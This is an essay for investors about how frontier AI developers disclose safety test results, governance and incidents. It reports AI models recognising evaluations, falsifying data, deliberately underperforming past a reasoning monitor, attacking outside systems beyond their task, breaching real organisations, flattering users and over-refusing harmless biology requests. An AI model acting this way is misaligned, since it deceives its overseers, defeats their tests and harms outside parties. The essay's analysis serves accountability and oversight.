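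Astra scored 78% on an AI self-improvement test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. The company says this is below its threshold for High but does not give that threshold as a number in the text. Investors therefore cannot tell whether the next model is likely to cross it, even though self-improvement is the danger most closely tied to the industry's debate about slowing down.

Investors can also ask for test results on safeguards, including how often they block legitimate users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Both numbers matter to shareholders, since a model that refuses legitimate biologists loses customers.

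### How much a pass is worth

Tests can go wrong in ordinary ways. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, some early versions of the model found a clue to the answer in the name of a setting on the test computer. In a cyber test where Astra scored 100%, it once failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded by recalling a different, publicly known one. The developer can fix such faults if it reads the records of what the model did.

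A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it is harder to deal with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and on two of them it could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one scenario Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort setting, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

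A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention it. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to get better at recognising tests.

An invented example shows how quickly recognition can reduce the value of a pass. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance (*p*) that a model would do serious harm in real use. The test catches 90% of harmful models (*c*) that do not recognise it and none that do, while harmless models always pass. If *a* is the chance that a harmful model recognises the test, then:

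chance of harm after a pass = *p* × (1 − *c*(1 − *a*)) / (1 − *p* × *c*(1 − *a*))

| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test (*a*) | Chance of harm after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

A pass cuts the danger by almost nine-tenths if no harmful models recognise the test, but by less than half if half of them do. Apollo's 50.6% is not an estimate of *a*, because a model can mention a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Repeating the test helps only if the model recognises it in some runs and not in others, so ten thousand runs are no better than one if something about the scenario always gives the test away.

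OpenAI tried to correct for this. It simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When it excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on such work, though the correction misses awareness that neither model wrote down. It is weaker evidence that Astra is safe, because 34 in 54,218 would mean more than 600 serious cases per million tasks, and OpenAI warns that internal tasks do not directly measure how Astra will behave with customers.

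Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it underperforms by choice. But it makes a low score less reassuring than it would have been a year ago.

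A bad result can also be less alarming if the model recognised that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks, with internet access that appeared to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and attacked simulated outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

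Investors should treat a passed safety test as one piece of evidence and ask how the company checks the result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the Astra system card, reports that serious misbehaviour roughly halved. It does not mention the main reason to doubt that result, which is that the model may recognise tests.

Investors can ask companies to state how often each model showed signs of recognising a safety test, and how the results change without those cases. They can also ask companies to report six months after release how the rate of serious misbehaviour in real use compares with the rate that the tests predicted.

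The comparison after release is probably the more useful of the two. It takes time, and monitors miss some cases, but over several models it would show whether a company's tests predict how its models behave in use.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who get only a few days to test a model just before its release have little chance to find a problem or persuade anyone to act on it. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which could give them more time, and Sam Altman has pledged that OpenAI will do the same.

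From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies kept a right of approval over non-public evidence, so METR declared that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had held back additional information important to METR's conclusions.

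Investors can ask any outside evaluator for that declaration. It lets a company protect its secrets while readers still learn whether the missing parts would change their conclusions. Without it, a company could approve the reassuring evidence and remove the rest.

Whether embedded evaluators are worth much will depend on the terms:

Investors can ask a company to name the outside evaluators who work inside it, and to state who chose them, who pays them and when their work began. They can ask whether these evaluators can examine models before wide internal use, read chains of thought and speak to staff in private. They can also ask what the evaluators may publish without the company's approval, and whether the company has ended or restricted any evaluator's access.

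Three days are too short for a serious study of a model that may recognise tests, but evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to depend on it for income or access, and may start to share its view of what is normal. A fixed contract that the company cannot end over an unwelcome finding would reduce this problem, as would rotating the evaluators every few years.

### What safety gets in staff and computing

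OpenAI's figure of 200,000 chip-hours is equivalent to running 1,000 older Nvidia chips, the type OpenAI uses as its unit, for a little over eight days. The figure covers only one part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards and excludes the computing used by the attacking models. Without the company's total, nobody can tell whether that amount is generous.

A percentage would be easier to interpret. Of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, 1% for safety would be $89 million and 5% would be $445 million. But "safety" can cover many kinds of work, and a developer that counts them all could report a large share while doing little research into why models misbehave. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and also easier to sell. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's use of tools for customers has a "significant compute cost",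 which could easily exceed what a company spends on that research.

> State the share of staff and of computing used for (a) research into making models safe, (b) testing before release and (c) monitoring and safeguards while models are in use. Define each category, keep the definitions the same from year to year, and state how much each amount has grown.

Growth matters because the share of computing used for safety can fall while the amount rises. If a company doubles its computing for safety and triples its total, the share drops by a third. More computing also does not guarantee better safety work, and the work can improve without it. OpenAI says better methods now let it attack its own models more effectively with the same computing. The figures are most useful for spotting a company that announces greater dangers every year while cutting the share of computing it uses to study them.

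Companies may object that competitors could use these numbers. Exact chip counts might reveal something about the next model, but rounded percentages for the past year would reveal little.

### Promises that change

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and others reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

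A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones may end up with the most powerful models. The new policy also requires regular risk reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the danger that the company's own models might sabotage its work, and sets out the separate claims that support its judgement. Critics can challenge each claim, which they could not do with a bare promise to pause.

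The argument against the change is that the pledge no longer applies when competitors are close, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Shareholders face a lower risk of a long voluntary delay but a higher risk that the company will go ahead with a dangerous model. They need to know what counts as a "significant lead", who measures it and whether Anthropic thinks it has one now.

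OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because of its own internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. The decision to shelve it is better evidence of caution than any written commitment in a safety framework.

But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework. METR listed the framework's tracked dangers as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Going out of scope is not a separate category, although OpenAI counts unrequested cyberattacks by a model as part of its cyber risk. GPT-6 Astra also went out of scope in some of AISI's simulations, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, such as a higher failure rate or weaker safeguards. Shareholders could ask what result accounted for the difference,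 since the next release may depend on the same criterion.

The two cases make it hard to judge what a written pledge is worth by itself. Anthropic changed its pledge before outsiders could see whether the company would keep it, and OpenAI held back a model although no published threshold clearly required it to. Investors should ask for both the pledge and a record of what the company did when a test went badly.

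Smaller policy changes also deserve attention, because they can move a threshold with little publicity. By the time Claude Opus 4.8 was released in late May, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3. Under an earlier version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people make new biological or chemical weapons. Now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this a strictly harder threshold to reach and pointed out that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy but as a clarification in the system card. Anthropic may be right that such experts are the real bottleneck, but a model that would have met the old threshold might not meet the new one, and the company should tell shareholders this itself.

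> Give at least 30 days' public notice before weakening any threshold, test, safeguard or condition for release. Show the old and new wording side by side, give the reasons for the change, and name the body that approved it. State whether any model in training or awaiting release would have failed under the old wording.

Advance notice of a change gives investors and outside experts time to object, unlike the explanation that California requires afterward. Changes that make a framework stricter should not require advance notice, because delaying them benefits nobody. The final sentence of the request matters most, because it distinguishes general improvements from changes made to suit one product.

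### Who should see what

Shareholders do not need to receive all this information themselves. METR's proposal *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, published on 27 June 2025, covers areas for transparency about risk and technical questions that a developer could answer, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR described the proposal as preliminary and below its usual standard for publication.

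The proposal includes options for disclosure to different recipients. A developer could share information with government bodies, with outside researchers or through trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an automated summary. Shareholders could adapt the idea like this:

| Recipient | What the company could share | What shareholders would learn |
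| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Results next to thresholds, outside testers' access, changes to commitments | All of it |
| Outside researchers | Versions without safeguards, chains of thought | The researchers' published findings |
| A trusted intermediary | Evidence on internal security and monitoring | Whether the intermediary agrees with the company |
| Government bodies | Details of possible weapons and attacks | That the company has shared them, and when |

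A company that refuses to publish something can still say who else has seen it. "We cannot publish this, but AISI had four weeks to examine it and has done so" is a much better answer than "This is confidential". Shareholders must still trust the reviewer, so they should ask who pays it and whether it may disagree publicly.

### What disclosure could make worse

METR acknowledged that disclosure could give developers a reason not to discover risks. A company that never looks for a problem has no bad news to publish. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If investors sold shares in a company for admitting this and kept shares in a competitor that had not checked, they would give both companies a reason not to measure it.

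Investors can discourage companies from avoiding tests that might reveal problems by asking for a list of planned tests before the results are known, then asking which ones the company skipped and why. They should treat a missing test as an unknown, never as a pass. Outside evaluators who choose their own tests also help, because the company cannot avoid a finding by not testing for it. Companies will still have some incentive to avoid bad results, and shareholders who want candid answers will sometimes have to accept bad news.

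Companies also say that details help people who want to misuse a model, and this is true of some details. OpenAI withheld the name of the browser that Astra broke into, the method it used and the scenarios behind its biology safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed how long the attack took, how much help the model had and which version of the browser it defeated. Investors need that kind of information, and it would not help anyone repeat the attack. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, since the next model may learn the answers in training. Investors should ask for scores, conditions and the identity of the checkers, and state explicitly that they are not asking for methods.

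The objection about timing is serious. Developers release models in a hurry, so a report due before release competes with other work, and safety staff may end up writing documents instead of testing. OpenAI clarified its account of Astra's alignment tests six days after publishing the system card, and nearly two weeks later corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. It deserves credit for showing the changes openly, but they suggest that release-day reports are not always finished. Reports tied to releases also don't cover models that stay inside the company.

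A quarterly report would avoid much of the rush and could cover internal models, but a dangerous model might be on sale for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it. Investors would then be relying on results from the previous model, which works only if each model is only modestly more capable than the last and the safeguards have some margin. A sensible compromise is a short statement on release day that lists the results beside their thresholds and notes any exceptions, followed by a full report within 30 days. The company could also report quarterly on models used only internally that are clearly more capable than those on sale, leaving out their names and planned release dates.

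## What to ask about the board's oversight of risk

A safety test protects shareholders only if the result reaches someone who can hold back the model. At Anthropic the chief executive makes that decision, and at OpenAI senior leaders made it for GPT-6 Astra. These people also answer for sales. The board of directors supervises them, so an investor should first find out whether the board could overrule them in time:

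Investors can ask who, apart from the chief executive, can stop the release of a frontier model or withdraw one from sale. They can also ask what information these people receive before each release and how many days in advance, whether these people have ever delayed, stopped or reversed a release, and what happened.

The number of days directors have to read a system card before a launch matters because the card can run to hundreds of pages, and directors who get it the night before can do little except approve the launch. The company may well answer that the board has never intervened. That could mean that its managers are cautious or that the directors hear only good news. To judge which is more likely, an investor needs to know how the board gets its information.

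### How warnings reach the board

A request can ask the company to disclose:

- which board committee oversees dangerous model capabilities, who its members are and what its written charter says;
- what those members know about AI, or about safety in another high-risk industry;
- how often the committee met in the past year, and who reported to it;
- whether safety staff and outside evaluators can contact it without going through management, and meet it without managers present;
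- how an employee's warning reaches the directors, and how many warnings did so in the past year;
- whether anyone's pay depends on release dates or on revenue from new models, and whether a safety failure would reduce it.

Without a charter, each committee can assume that another is overseeing the risk. At least one committee member should understand the technical evidence, but they don't all need to be AI researchers. Someone who has run drug trials or investigated air crashes knows how to question a reassuring test result.

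A board committee that meets quarterly probably meets too rarely. Anthropic released at least three models within ten weeks this autumn, so such a committee could have missed two of them. Directors cannot review every test, and companies can fairly object that release decisions are a manager's job. A sensible rule would require managers to convene the committee whenever a model reaches a capability threshold or someone wants to waive a release condition.

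California's SB 53 already requires part of what investors would ask for on employee warnings. Large developers must give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report. The company could therefore publish the number of reports without identifying anyone. A count of zero is ambiguous because staff may not trust the channel. Investors can also ask whether the channel is open to contractors and other employees, whom the law does not cover.

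After serious security failures, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' bonuses for the 2025 financial year to cybersecurity. A frontier developer could do the same for safety, but bonuses will have little effect on people who own a large part of the company. Dario Amodei's 245 million Anthropic shares were worth almost $30 billion on 3 December, so a 5% fall in the price would cost him about $1.5 billion on paper. He and the other co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their financial incentive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it. Investors' questions about bonuses therefore matter more for the managers who run launches.

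### What Delaware courts look for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe them. Directors must decide honestly on whatever managers bring to them and make a good-faith effort to ensure that they hear about serious problems.

This duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and compensation over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. The judge thought the claim was weak and approved a modest settlement, but he wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must show that the directors either set up no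 reporting system or consciously ignored the one they had, and that they knew they were failing in their duty.

For two decades, courts dismissed nearly all claims that directors had failed to oversee risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that directors had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and passed inspections. The court replied that this did not show the board itself was monitoring safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

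The Boeing case (2021) followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Managers mentioned safety to the board only when they chose to, and employees had no way to bring complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the board treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the main claim to proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns and a director with experience in aviation safety. Neither court found the directors liable, because both ruled only on whether the allegations were strong enough for each case to continue.

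A frontier developer whose management did not pass test results to the board would resemble Blue Bell. Before suing, shareholders can look for evidence of this in the company's records, which Delaware law lets them inspect if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited inspections to formal documents, including minutes and papers prepared for the board, so what a committee writes down matters more.

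### Why the duty is untested on AI

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer's directors failed to oversee the dangers of a model. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. Shareholders also normally bring this kind of suit after a disaster has cost the company a lot of money.

The duty is strongest where a company has broken the law. In 2009, a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, in a case about the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, but until January 2026 no American law dealt specifically with the catastrophic risks of frontier models. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a board has no way of knowing whether its company does so, shareholders can argue that the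 board has failed to oversee legal compliance.

Shareholders who sue directors over poor risk oversight could still easily lose. In 2020, SolarWinds, a software company, disclosed that hackers had used its product to break into thousands of its customers' systems. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack. A judge dismissed their claim in 2022, partly because the board had assigned the subject to committees, even though they had done little with it. A committee that does little may therefore still protect directors in court. An investor should ask how often the committee met and what it changed.

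The cases give directors mixed incentives. A charter and regular reports protect them from the charge that they set up no oversight system. But once they have received a written warning, shareholders can accuse them of ignoring it. Some lawyers may therefore advise a board to keep safety discussions brief and general. Investors can make it easier for a company to answer by asking about the board's procedure, the number of meetings and any decisions, while letting the minutes stay confidential.

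The type of company matters too. AI is Anthropic's core business, as ice cream was Blue Bell's, whereas Alphabet's lawyers could describe frontier models as one of many risks. Courts outside Delaware may also take a different view. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It divides ownership and control among five classes of shares, described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and by NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

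| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
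| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain matters only | No |

Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide most shareholder votes. If they cannot reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It has no fixed end date, but it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The first confidential draft of the prospectus did not include the founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 10% of the company, so their voting power far exceeds their economic stake.

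### What the Trust can do

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the choice of the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said it expected the trustees to focus on long-range issues rather than everyday decisions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test future models carefully.

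The Trust cannot stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, although it can replace directors who refuse to do so. Replacing directors could take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. The Trust is therefore better placed to change who runs Anthropic after a bad decision than to prevent the decision.

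The Trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. On 7 October, before the listing, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors in Trust seats and three in other seats. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly on whether to overrule him. Shareholders should check whether the tie-breaking rule still applies after the listing.

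The founders can also abolish the Trust, but NPR reported that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". thezvi also concluded that the two groups together could overrule the Trust. Anthropic had a reason to keep the option of abolishing the Trust, since it called the Trust an experiment that it might need to correct.

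None of the current trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre. thezvi expects the Trust to be good at governance but does not regard it as a safety body. That makes it more important for investors to know what advice the trustees receive.

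Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors have reason to ask how independent the board is, because the founders' majority exempts the company from Nasdaq's usual rules on independent directors. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

Investors can ask the company to disclose whether the trustees and the safety and risk committee receive test results before each release, whether they can question safety staff in private, and whether the company has ever refused them information. They can also ask how many Trust-elected seats are vacant and who breaks a tie. If the agreement that governs the Trust is not already public, they can ask the company to publish it.

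Anthropic could list the releases it delayed for safety in the report that Delaware law already requires. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public purpose. Shareholders who own at least $2 million of a listed benefit corporation's shares can also sue to make directors balance the interests properly, and New York City's pension funds already held more than that before the offering. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it.

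### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The power to stop a release is clearer at OpenAI. In its October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the Group's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own conditions. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It also agreed that the Group's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

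The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the Group's board but could attend its meetings as an observer. Most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so they were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI's account of the Astra release mentions an internal advisory group and the company's leaders. An investor in Microsoft, or in OpenAI once it lists, could ask whether the safety committee also reviewed Astra, and whether the committee or management shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If management alone decided to release the one and shelve the other, the company may have acted carefully without using its strongest safeguard, the committee.

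### The dispute over Alphabet's charter

Alphabet has no trust or foundation above its board. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. In 2026 three investors asked the board to give a committee a written duty to oversee AI. They were SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents investors; Parnassus Investments, an American fund manager; and PFA, a Danish pension company.

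The investors' proposal would amend the charter of Alphabet's Audit Committee to cover the responsible development and use of AI, and AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would discuss significant matters with the full board, including regulatory risks and whether Alphabet follows its own AI policies. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the investors complained that in October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters, where they had been since 2020. SHARE (2026) said that this "diffuses accountability across the Board" and that Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and others had already assigned oversight of AI to a committee.

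Alphabet's board answered a similar proposal in 2024 by saying that it and its committees already oversaw AI risks. It can now also point to the separate Risk and Compliance Committee that Alphabet agreed to create in 2025 to settle a shareholder suit over antitrust violations. The board's argument has some merit. AI affects nearly everything Google sells, so the full board needs to discuss it, and handing it to one committee could let the other directors stop paying attention.

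But a committee can prepare the full board's discussion without replacing it. If directors already do the work, writing it into a charter costs them little, and shareholders would know whom to ask. The weaker part of the proposal is its choice of committee and subject. An audit committee is busy with the accounts, and Boeing's did not make up for the lack of a safety committee. Human rights also cover only part of the danger from a model that can build weapons or break into computers. An investor worried about frontier models could write:

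Investors can ask the board to amend the charter of the Risk and Compliance Committee to make it responsible for overseeing dangerous capabilities in frontier models. They can also ask the board to require managers to inform the committee before releasing, or widely using inside the company, any model that has reached a threshold in the safety framework.

### Whether insulation protects safety

Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can hold back a profitable model without fearing for their jobs. Anthropic announced in April that it would restrict access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders helped the company delay Mythos for several months. He added that they felt ahead of their competitors at the time, so the episode does not show what they would do if they were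 behind.

Insulation has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. Three-year returns do not show how a company handles a rare disaster.

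The argument against insulating founders from shareholders is that founders could use the same power to release a dangerous model, and nobody could vote them out. For years, Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders had identified the risk long before that agreement, though having more votes might not have allowed them to prevent the harm.

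Formal control can also fail when money is at stake. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits when they dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the case is an imperfect guide to a dispute over a model. But it shows that directors need the support of staff and funders to keep a decision in place.

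Anthropic's employees have even more at stake. NPR put their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so a delay that took 5% off the share price would cost the average employee over $2 million on paper. Many joined because they care about safety, and they may accept the loss. But a company's special shares do not remove its employees' financial interest in the share price.

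On balance, insulating a board from shareholders makes it easier for directors to be cautious, but doesn't make them more likely to be. How well it works depends on who is in control and whether anyone independent can see what they do. It also strengthens the case for disclosure, because shareholders who cannot remove directors have few other ways to hold them to account.

### The White House accord

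On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirement. It commits each company to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
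2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The fourth commitment is close to what supporters of the Alphabet proposal wanted, and Google's chief executive has now signed it. Zuckerberg said boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

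The wording leaves room for weak compliance. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so weak controls could pass, as a lax framework could under the Illinois law. The committee must see that problems are fixed, but the accord does not say that it can stop a release until they are. Nor does the accord name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. Investors can ask each signatory to fill these gaps:

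Investors can ask which board committee is designated under the accord, who its members are and what definition of independence the company uses. They can ask who the outside auditor or evaluator is, who chose it, who pays it, and whether it judged the controls adequate or only checked that they worked as designed. They can also ask how many problems the internal team and the auditor reported in the past year, how many of those the company has fixed, and whether it released any model with a reported problem unresolved.

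A company that signed the accord can't easily call these questions unreasonable, because it promised the President that it would do the work they cover. If it has not yet appointed a committee or an auditor, it can give a date by which it will, and any claim that it already complies must be true. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but their shareholders can ask whether their boards have adopted the same four controls and, if not, which ones they consider unnecessary.

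## What to ask about incidents, liability and insurance

Even a well-run board will sometimes learn that one of the company's models has done damage. Shareholders then need to know what happened, how soon the company noticed and who will pay. A request could read:

> For the past financial year, state what the company counts as a reportable safety incident and who decides in doubtful cases. Give the number of incidents at each level of severity, including near misses. For each serious incident, state when it began, when the company discovered it and when the company disclosed it. Describe what the company changed afterwards. List the pending lawsuits and investigations over harm from the company's models. State what the company has promised to pay customers if a model causes them a loss, and give the limits and main exclusions of its insurance for such losses.

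### What counts as an incident

Investors can first ask how a company defines an incident, because a narrow definition lets it report fewer of them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, that it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the model flattered users too much. A definition limited to hacking would exclude that case, even though eight states are now suing OpenAI over a chatbot they say it built to be too agreeable. A good definition covers harm from ordinary use as well as misuse and models that exceed their authorised limits.

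In November 2025 the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. State laws have since required companies to report incidents to officials, mostly in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular reports on misuse. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus also describes a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them. Such reports are useful, but they mostly show a company catching someone else's wrongdoing. A company has less reason to be open when its own model or staff were at fault.

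Investors could suggest a scale like this one if the company has none:

| Level | What happened | What to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A model exceeded its limits but affected nobody outside the company | A quarterly count |
| 2 | A model reached outside people or systems, with no known lasting harm | A quarterly count and a short description of each case |
| 3 | A model exposed private data, caused a large financial loss or contributed to an injury | A statement within days of confirming the facts, then a full report |
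| 4 | A model contributed to deaths or to damage on a large scale | The same, with regular updates |

The EU's code of practice provides a template for the full report. Companies that follow the code tell officials when the incident happened, whom it harmed, how the model was involved, the root cause and what they have corrected. They update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Shareholders could ask for a redacted copy.

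### How long outsiders waited in 2026

The lags below are ranges where the table gives a month instead of a day.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became known | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 3 days after it ended |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during evaluations | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
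| OpenAI agents breached Australia's Medicare portal | June | September | 63 to 121 days |
| Google's AI was involved in a breach | May | Google confirmed it in September | 93 to 152 days |

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for four days Microsoft shareholders could not have connected the news with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. The main reports followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, and METR's report put the number of agents that took part at about 700. Until then, investors could not tell whether the fault was in one agent or shared by hundreds, which would need different repairs.

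In July and August, investors could also have assumed that the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's first incident of this kind, because they could not have known that OpenAI's agents had breached the Medicare portal a month earlier. Microsoft's annual report for the year to 30 June was due during those two months, so its readers had to judge Microsoft's stake in OpenAI without knowing about the Medicare breach.

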